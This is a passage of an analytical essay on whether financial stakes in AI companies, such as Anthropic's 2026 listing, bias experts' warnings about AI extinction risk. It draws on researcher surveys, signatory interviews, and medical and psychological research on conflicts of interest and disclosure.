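Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, and at the end of the first day investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. At that value, a 0.001% stake was worth $17.5 million.

Much of that wealth existed on paper before the listing. The listing gave it a daily price and a market in which holders could eventually sell, although insiders usually have to wait some months. It also tied their wealth more closely to what people say about AI, since a frightening or reassuring remark can now move the share price the same day. By Thompson's test, employees who signed the extinction statement in 2023, and investors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, may have a far more serious conflict today if they have kept their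 shares. This can't have influenced signatures they gave three years earlier, but it matters for any statements they sign in the future.

Fortune reported that the seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Keeping that pledge would make each founder's personal stake much smaller, though the remaining fifth would still be worth a great deal of money. The pledge doesn't reduce their interest in power, because the company's structure lets them keep their votes after donating the shares.

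Securities law complicates matters because it requires companies to warn people. A company offering shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission that discusses the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits something needed to avoid misleading them, and they don't have to prove intent to deceive. After a listing, a separate rule against fraud also covers what executives tell the market in speeches and essays, but investors suing under it must show at least recklessness.

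A warning in a prospectus is very weak evidence of what the executives believe. Lawyers include every serious risk they can think of, because a risk the company has disclosed is harder to sue over later. An unworried company would therefore list the danger almost as readily as a worried one. The law also discourages executives from contradicting themselves. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of agents might soon seize the internet, so he could hardly have let Anthropic tell investors in November that its technology was safe.

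In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Investors who worry about losing control of AI will find this alarming, but they may also see it as a forecast of rapid growth. The theory that warnings about AI serve as advertising is therefore more plausible here than for the 2023 statement, which did not mention any company's prospects. However, Anthropic would have risked a lawsuit by leaving the information out.

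Executives' voluntary statements are more informative than the disclosures the law requires. Within two weeks of Anthropic's listing, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, this time with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as including compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Amodei had warned about AI only to sell the shares, he could have stopped once they were sold. It is also unusual for a company to request a legal limit on how fast it may improve its models when its new shareholders have just paid for growth, although they would mind the limit less if it also applied to the competitors behind it.

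On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Brockman had helped to fund the campaign against state AI laws the year before. He may have changed his mind after the events of the summer, or he may prefer limits that the companies negotiate among themselves to limits that a legislature imposes.

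## Whether people without a company stake judge the risk differently

If company money explains the warnings, people who receive it should be more worried than people who don't. About 110 of the extinction statement's original signatories were AI scientists with no company in their affiliation line, but the list alone can't be used to test this because researchers who disagreed with the statement didn't sign. A better test is to ask a broad group of researchers who had not volunteered an opinion.

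### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round, which took place that October, a few months after CAIS published the statement. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. They found 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Respondents could earn $50 for about 16 minutes' work.

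Nearly all of them answered a general question in which they had to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each also got one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median answer | Gave 10% or more |
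|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row gives reason to doubt the exact percentages. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the respondents asked about loss of control gave a higher median. Grace and her colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The answers are better evidence that concern is common than that the risk is 5%.

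The survey question also covered "disempowerment", so someone might answer 10% because they expect machines to take over most decisions while people live on. That would be bad, but it is not what the extinction statement warned about. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction.

Many researchers were worried but not alarmed. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. But 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, which is fairly close to what the statement's signatories asked for.

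The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. According to Alexander, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. He cites this to show that experts without ties to the big companies are "just as concerned" as those with them. The result does show that many researchers are concerned, but the comparison also needs a figure for experts with ties, which he doesn't give.

### Industry and academic respondents compared

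In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, and also 5% to extremely bad outcomes on the general question. Industry respondents were slightly more optimistic, giving 12.75% to extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% among academics.

This counts against the idea that a company salary makes researchers talk up the danger. It also counts against Yampolskiy's opposite suggestion that a salary makes them dismiss it, unless the two effects cancel out.

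The comparison is rough, though. "Industry" includes employees of any company, and the published figures don't separate out the leading AI developers, whose staff own the shares that critics worry about. Medians can also hide large differences when people answer in round numbers. If 45% of industry respondents and 30% of academics had given 10% or more, both medians could still have been 5%. Industry employees were also less likely to take part, and in samples the researchers checked, they were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.

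Company leaders and outsiders disagree about how fast AI will improve. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes an expert panel whose median member expected significantly less progress than the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did. These leaders profit when investors believe in rapid progress, but they also see new models months before anyone else, so either their financial interest or what they know from early access could explain the difference.

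### Who answered, and who paid

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size, but the researchers who didn't respond may hold different views. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have said the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. That is a fairly small difference between the two groups, and the worry would be rare only if the difference were much larger. Even if only a quarter of non-respondents shared it, about 30% of all the researchers contacted would.

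People with strong views do turn up when they know the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what an audience at Harvard thought before a discussion. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in the second row of the table, who were asked nearly the same question.

AI Impacts has a good answer to the charge that its survey had a similar selection bias. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. People who had hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have taken part because it worried them. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up.

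Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a higher median, 9%. One table in the paper shows a much larger contrast, with 71% of this group giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but another puts the group's median for the same outcomes at 5%, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, but people who already worry may also think about it more.

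The survey is the main evidence that independent researchers share the concern, but two of the statement's signatories, Moskovitz and Tallinn, helped to fund it, and both had a stake in an AI company. The money came from Moskovitz's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn. The paper also thanks Tallinn and Hendrycks for their help.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. The first point eases concern about pressure from funders but does less to address shared beliefs, since AI Impacts and its donors were worried about AI before the survey began. The stronger defence is that her team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so other people can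 check the results without having to trust her.

### Surveys that found less concern

Grace and colleagues list several studies by other researchers who got lower estimates by asking different people or asking differently. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, 88 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts in the same study gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%.

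These figures are the best evidence for the sceptics. The superforecasters had neither a company stake nor a career in the field, and their estimate was about an eighth of the AI experts'. The highest estimate came from people who study existential risk for a living, many of whom work for universities and charities. In this study, therefore, greater worry went with a professional interest in the subject rather than a stake in an AI company. That interest may distort their judgement, or they may know more, or they may have chosen the job because they were already worried.

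Even a superforecaster who held the lowest of these estimates, 0.38%, could have signed the statement without contradiction. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent to about 30 million expected deaths, which is more than enough to make the risk a global priority.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that let researchers name their own worries, and only 3% mentioned existential risk. They more often named misinformation, job losses and surveillance. This seems to be the survey that Grace criticises for its 4% response rate.

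The two results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. In Grace's own survey, 86% of respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the 11 scenarios. That finding supports critics such as Calo, who wanted more attention given to present harms, but it doesn't suggest that outsiders reject the warning.

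Differences in expertise also complicate the comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic AI safety ideas. The general public has even less of a stake, but also less knowledge. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Many of them may have got the idea from the executives whose motives are in dispute, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

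Support among researchers for slowing AI progress may have grown since 2023, when 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future and 39% chose faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions were different, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

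### Why outsiders signed the pause letter

Nobody seems to have interviewed the extinction statement's signatories systematically, but two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for the pause letter. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked whether the letter's early signatories believed what they had signed. They sent 143 emails, mostly to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Most of the people they quote were academics, though a few ran companies.

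In the students' study of the letter calling for a six-month pause, a large majority of signatories did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one of them put it. The students don't give an exact count of those who signed for reasons other than extinction. Almost none of the signatories had much hope that the pause would happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

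They signed because they wanted developers to slow down, regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. The signatories described dangers including misinformation, fraud, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher whose main fear was extinction, thought even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

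These interviews weaken an assumption that defenders of open letters often make, that a signatory with nothing to gain must believe the text. A professor can sign a letter for its expected effect, just as an executive can. This is less likely with the extinction statement, because its only sentence is about extinction, and a signatory who rejected that part would have had nothing left to agree with. Still, someone who cared mainly about misinformation might have signed it to get governments interested in AI.

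Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the pause letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He signed it anyway, partly because the names already on it gave it a chance of having an impact. If people without a company stake signed the extinction statement for similar reasons, their signatures are not fully independent of those of the famous signatories, including company heads.

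The students wrote the paper for a course, and they acknowledge that their small sample was biased. About a quarter of the people they emailed took part, and the paper leaves out the views of researchers who opposed the letter.

### People who gave up a stake

Employees who leave an AI company over its dangers offer a different kind of evidence, because they had an interest and acted against it.

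Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares by leaving OpenAI without promising not to criticise it. After the company's exit terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned. His willingness to lose the shares counts as evidence, however much he eventually kept. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo has put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

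If money means less to somebody who expects the world to end, Kokotajlo's refusal is more convincing evidence that he believed in the danger. If he thought he had only a 20% chance of living to enjoy $2 million, he might have valued it at around $400,000, whereas someone who was only pretending to believe this would have given up the full value.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Time covered it in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). Six of the thirteen withheld their names. Readers can't look up anonymous signatories' interests, which weakens their signatures as evidence. However, employees whose alarm helped their employer would have had no need to hide. These six feared the consequences of speaking,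 much as Krueger said researchers had feared for their careers before 2023.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before the company went public. According to SmarterArticles, he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, responded that current risks were low but that AI might kill everyone within ten years. CBS News reported his estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added that Hubinger was describing the risk without proper safeguards.

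Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field backed Hubinger. One was Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano is not a complete outsider, since he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. Hinton, who was pictured with the article, had earlier put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%.

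Coxon and Hubinger both thought the danger was serious, although Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic and Hubinger kept his. They differed over whether to keep working for a company building the technology. An employee's shares bear more obviously on that decision than on the size of the risk, so one would expect a conflict of interest to have its effect there. Their disagreement fits that expectation, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

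Public departures are also a biased sample, because researchers who leave because they find the work dull or the talk of extinction silly rarely publicize their reasons widely. Those who leave in protest may also acquire new conflicts of interest. Kokotajlo, for example, started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and its income and reputation depend partly on people taking the warning seriously.

### Whether Hinton and Bengio were unaffiliated

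Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, two sentences after mentioning that Hinton quit his job at Google. The claim is true of Hinton only from May 2023, when he left Google after about ten years. Google had recruited him by buying a start-up he founded with two of his students.

Hinton belongs with the people who gave up an industry tie. He saw Google's systems from the inside, and any shares he kept would have given him a reason to reassure the public about Google's products. But he has had industry money, so his view can't show what a scientist who never had any would conclude.

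Bengio fits Alexander's description better. He has spent most of his career as a professor in Montreal, although he also co-founded Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow later bought. Neither man depended on a leading AI developer for a salary when he signed, a narrower claim than Alexander's and easier to defend.

### Worried people who join AI companies

Even a large, well-run survey comparing company employees with outsiders would be hard to interpret, because people choose where to work. If 30% of young AI researchers were seriously worried about extinction, and they were three times as likely as the others to join a company that advertises its concern for safety, about 56% of its new researchers would be worried, almost twice the share in the field. A critic could mistake this difference for an effect of owning shares, even though nobody had changed their mind for money.

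Some worried people also refuse to work for AI companies, and others leave, as Coxon did. Their absence could hide any tendency for owning shares to make employees more alarmed. Equal medians in industry and academia might therefore mean that money has no effect, or that several effects roughly balance.

Academics are also an imperfect comparison group, because some hold grants from AI companies, consult for them or hope to be hired by them. A survey that sorts people by main employer therefore compares people with stronger industry ties to people with weaker ones. If these ties influence judgement, the measured difference would be smaller than the difference between people with ties and people with none.

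The AI Impacts surveys compare different groups at a single time, so they can't show whether anyone's estimate changed when they changed employers. A study that followed the same researchers for several years, and asked them the same question before and after they joined or left a company, would address much of this problem.

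## What studies of funding and disclosure have found

For decades, medical researchers have compared the conclusions of people who received company money with those of people who did not. Far fewer researchers have made this comparison for AI. The medical results give a rough idea of how far a financial interest shifts expert opinion. Psychologists and economists have also run experiments on whether disclosing an adviser's interest protects the people who rely on the advice. Almost none of this work concerned open letters. Company money in medicine also usually gives experts a reason to call a product safe, whereas signatories of the extinction statement were calling AI dangerous.

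### Company money and favourable conclusions

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled findings from 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies had favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51) and favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often (1.17 to 1.37).

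The evidence was weakest on whether a product does harm, the question closest to the extinction statement. Only four papers covered it, and their pooled ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, too wide to tell whether sponsorship made any difference.

Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment), so worse methods did not explain the gap in conclusions. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results (a ratio of 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Authors have more freedom when they summarize a trial than when they run it, and the extinction statement gave signatories only a conclusion to sign, without results.

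These ratios don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies choose which products to test and may pay mainly for studies they expect to go well. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares 409 trials that all had some industry sponsorship. When at least one author worked in industry, 91.5% of the trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 78.8% when none did. The paper's odds ratio of 2.9 makes this difference sound larger than it is, since 91.5% is only about 1.16 times 78.8%.

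Trials differ greatly from signed statements. Documents in which people interpret evidence produced by others are a closer comparison. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed such documents and estimated how much more often they recommended a drug or device when their authors had a financial conflict of interest.

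| Type of document | Documents pooled | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| All four types combined | all of these | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Opinion pieces, which the reviewers defined as commentaries, editorials and letters, are the closest match to a signed statement and had the highest ratio. The reviewers' figures imply that roughly 70% of pieces by authors with a conflict were favourable, compared with 27% of the others. The reviewers suggest that opinion writers have more room for interpretation, because narrative reviews are peer reviewed and guideline panels increasingly follow standard methods.

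The figure for opinion pieces is very uncertain, however. It is based on four studies whose results varied considerably, and its confidence interval includes no effect. Only the combined figure is statistically significant, and the reviewers decided to calculate it after seeing the separate figures. They also judged that 15 of their 21 studies had not properly accounted for other differences between the documents, such as the drugs or patients they covered. But 11 of the studies relied on authors' disclosures and so counted authors with hidden ties as independent, which would tend to make the ratio too low.

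A signature is in one respect more like a committee vote than an editorial, because the signatory says yes or no to somebody else's text. Nejstgaard and colleagues had much better data on individual votes in American drug and device committees. Across 17,816 votes, members with a financial conflict voted for approval 1.14 times as often as members without one (1.07 to 1.21). This effect is small but fairly well established. The comparison is also imperfect, since committee members hear evidence on both sides and committees record every vote, whereas nobody recorded who declined to sign the extinction statement.

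Even if an interest in an AI company made people more likely to sign by the same ratios as those found in medicine, that bias would explain only a small part of the list. The list of 31 May 2023 had 376 names, 68 of them company signatories. At the ratio for votes, about 60 of the 68 would have signed without the interest (68 ÷ 1.14), so it would account for about eight names. At the ratio for opinion pieces, it would account for 42, which is most of the company signatories but would still leave 334 people on the list.

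### When the interest favours alarm

That calculation assumes that money can push people towards issuing a warning as strongly as towards approving a drug. Most of the medical evidence can't test this assumption, but a few cases nearly do.

In the same BMJ review, which included 12 guidelines on mammography, those with a radiologist among their authors recommended routine breast cancer screening 2.10 times as often as the others (interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists often earn money from screening, but they may also take the danger more seriously because they spend their days looking for tumours. The nearest equivalents in AI are people whose job is to reduce the risk, such as the Open Philanthropy staff on the signature list. The comparison is apt, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single study and the interval is again consistent with no effect.

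*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on disclosure, gives the example of a mechanic who recommends costly repairs. Mechanics and radiologists can profit from alarm because they sell the remedy. By the same reasoning, an AI executive has most to gain from a warning when the company can offer a response to the danger, such as a model it describes as safer than its rivals'. The extinction statement didn't recommend any product, so an executive who wanted that benefit had to promote the company's product elsewhere.

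Companies can also benefit from unfavourable findings about a competitor's product. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight, has a separate category for reviews sponsored by competing industries. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 with no known industry sponsor. An executive who warns about other firms' freely downloadable models is in the competitor's position, but one who signs a statement about AI in general is not, because the statement also covers the executive's own products.

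A financial interest may affect research in surprising ways, even when its direction is obvious. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol. The sponsored experiments found smaller benefits than the independent ones, yet more of them concluded in the drug's favour (18 of 19 sponsored, against 21 of 28 independent). A company deciding whether to pay for human trials perhaps wants a realistic estimate of a drug's benefits, even if its scientists still describe the results favourably. An AI company likewise needs to know how dangerous its own models are, whatever it finds convenient to tell the public.

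### Industry ties in AI research

Most research on conflicts of interest in AI counts industry ties without testing their effects. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and had passed a third by 2024. It was higher at the most prestigious conferences than at small workshops (35% at one leading conference, compared with 18% at workshops).

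Bosten and Kleinberg treated every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, even if the research had nothing to do with the company's business. They did not check whether papers with industry authors reached different conclusions. To explain why the ties might matter, they cited research from other fields, including a 2007 study in which nutrition papers funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to favour the funder. Pooled figures tend to be smaller. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite a later review of nutrition research that found a ratio of 1.31, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.72.

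Machine-learning researchers rarely disclosed ties to companies. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found three explicit statements about a conflict of interest. Yet in 15% to 20% of the papers written only by university researchers, the acknowledgements included thanks to a company. The extinction statement's sign-up form didn't ask about shares or grants, which was therefore normal for the field that most of the statement's expert signatories came from.

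The same study found that industry papers discussed social impact at least as much as academic papers did. This is modest evidence against the idea that a company salary stops researchers from discussing harm, though mentioning social impact in a paper is much easier than criticising an employer.

Ties to large technology companies are common among professors too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up the computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose research funding they could trace, 77 had received grants or awards from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the figure rose to 125 of 148, and to 32 of 33 among professors who had published on the ethics of AI. They could not trace the ties of more than a hundred other professors, who may well have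 had fewer.

Their definition is very broad, counting a doctoral fellowship from ten years ago the same as a current consultancy. It would also include Bengio, because their list of large technology companies has both OpenAI and Element AI, which he co-founded. Most professors who signed the extinction statement without naming a company might have some tie by this standard. Barring everyone with any past industry money would exclude many of the people defenders cite as independent, most of whom would have had only a mild conflict.

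Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, examined a case much closer to a public statement. In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers argued that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers commit to strong measures. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the seventeen had for-profit ties that the article didn't disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of companies including Databricks, Together AI and World Labs. Future regulation might affect all of these firms.

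A note later added to the article said that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" but did not name the affiliations. Readers could tell that a conflict existed, but not whose it was or how large.

A company that might face regulation benefits from the argument that regulation should wait, and Casper and colleagues compare this argument to the tobacco and oil industries' calls for more research. Krueger is not a neutral critic either, because he proposed the extinction statement. Still, anyone could check the affiliations. The case shows that people on the less alarmed side of the debate also leave out their interests, just as Tallinn and Aaronson did when they signed the extinction statement.

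Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account of how industry can influence research without fraud in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Most of their examples concern social media. They point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient test of statistical significance (p < 0.1) when they looked for benefits to users' well-being. In a study of the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a raw p-value of 0.015. A strict correction for testing many outcomes raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would have been significant under the threshold used for well-being.

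One of two mechanisms that bear directly on the extinction statement is "industrial selection", in which a company finds sincere scientists who already hold convenient views, funds them and leaves them alone. Over the years they publish more and rise to senior posts, and the field comes to agree with the company although nobody has changed their mind. A critic could apply this to AI safety, where companies have hired many worried researchers. But the largest technology firms had more money to spend on scientists and mostly wanted the public reassured, so the same mechanism would have favoured less worried researchers.

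The other mechanism is distraction. Coca-Cola paid for research linking obesity to lack of exercise, a real cause, but one that draws attention away from sugar. Calo and Whittaker similarly charged that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present dangers. But Coca-Cola's researchers blamed something other than the product, whereas the statement's signatories warned about AI itself. Such a warning would be an unusual way to distract people, though it could still work if they found the remote danger more interesting than the present ones.

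Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe companies that kept quiet about harm they had discovered. Asbestos firms were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers, and Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s. In both cases, the companies knew the most about the danger and had the most reason to hide it. If AI follows this pattern, companies' claims that their products are safe need the most scrutiny.

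### Advisers who disclose

Disclosure is meant to help readers discount advice by the right amount. This works only if readers can estimate how much a conflict of interest has distorted the advice and correct for it, and if disclosure doesn't make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested these conditions with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details.

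The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated the value of six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The rest were advisers, who could examine each jar closely before writing down a suggested value. The researchers paid all estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for their estimator's accuracy too, and others according to how far the estimate exceeded the true value. Roughly half of the advisers paid for overestimates had that incentive printed in large type under their advice.

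| How advisers earned money | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| From high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more, raising their average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more suspicious and set their own estimates about $2.50 further from the advice, but this was too little to make up for the worse advice. With disclosure, estimators earned less per round ($1.25, down from $1.59) and advisers earned more ($1.86, up from $1.50). Both differences in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

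The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the table's mean estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice raised their estimates. Individual guesses were further off, some much too high and others much too low.

Cain recognised the problem and described a second experiment, which had 261 participants and used real houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who earned more from high estimates suggested $236,137 when they didn't have to disclose this, and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand.

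Cain offers two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate what they say because they expect the other person to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who "has been warned", which psychologists call moral licensing.

Neither explanation applies easily to the extinction statement, because CAIS had fixed the wording. An executive who had declared a large shareholding could not have signed a stronger version to compensate. At most, the declaration might have made a doubtful signatory feel freer to sign. The risk of exaggeration is greater for whoever drafts a statement, and for executives giving speeches or writing essays, who can choose their own words and probabilities.

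Cain's finding about people who receive advice applies better here. In another study, he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The researchers told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high or too low, and told others only that the person "may have been trying" to influence them. None of the warnings significantly changed how strongly the suggestions influenced the students' answers.

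That last warning was about as vague as the policy article's note on "unlisted affiliations", so the study gives little reason to expect such a note to protect anyone. However, the extinction statement contains no number to pull readers' estimates towards it, only a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013, *The burden of disclosure*) found that people who receive a disclosure may also follow advice they no longer trust. Once advisers have admitted what they stand to gain, the person being advised can feel obliged to help them get it. A patient may not want to refuse a treatment if that would seem to accuse the doctor of greed. This probably matters little for a web page with hundreds of names, because readers don't have to face the signatories and can ignore them without offending anybody. A senator who has just heard a chief executive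 testify in person may feel more pressure.

### When people can avoid the conflict

In the coin experiments, the advisers could not refuse their incentive. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, studied what happens when advisers can. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid.

In the first of three experiments, with 97 pairs, advisers could not avoid the conflict, and disclosure again made their advice less accurate. Their advice was too high by an average of 92 dots when they had to disclose the conflict and 29 dots when they didn't.

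Next, 101 new advisers chose between earning $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option, which created a conflict of interest, was chosen by 63% of advisers when nobody would find out and 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high, compared with 62 without it, and 35% of the people advised got the right answer, compared with 14%. Among advisers who chose the conflict anyway, disclosure no longer led to greater exaggeration.

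A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was voluntary. In the voluntary group, everyone who rejected the conflict disclosed their decision, as did just over half of those who accepted it.

Voluntary disclosure worked partly because the researchers told people when an adviser had chosen to disclose nothing. Non-disclosure is often harder to notice. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films released without being shown to critics first earn more than films with bad reviews, because some viewers don't work out why there are no reviews. Readers of the extinction statement had the same problem, because a professor with no industry ties and a professor on leave at OpenAI could have identical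 entries, with nothing on the page to prompt questions about either.

These results suggest that disclosure can do more by changing which conflicts of interest people accept than by changing what readers believe. Hendrycks's career fits this pattern. He took no shares from xAI and gave up his stake in Gray Swan after critics drew attention to it. The experiment is less relevant to Altman or Amodei, who could hardly have left their companies to sign one sentence. They could easily have avoided disclosure by not signing, but then the list would have lacked some of its most informative names.

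The dots experiment also involved much less money than company shares can. Advisers gave up the chance of a few dollars, and many said they did so for ethical reasons. An early employee of Anthropic might have to give up millions. Sah and Loewenstein argue that a more tempting conflict is also more embarrassing to disclose, so having to disclose it is a stronger deterrent. This may be true for a doctor who accepts a free holiday from a drug company, but it seems less likely for shares in one's own employer, which few people in the industry would find embarrassing.

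### Whether readers discount too little or too much

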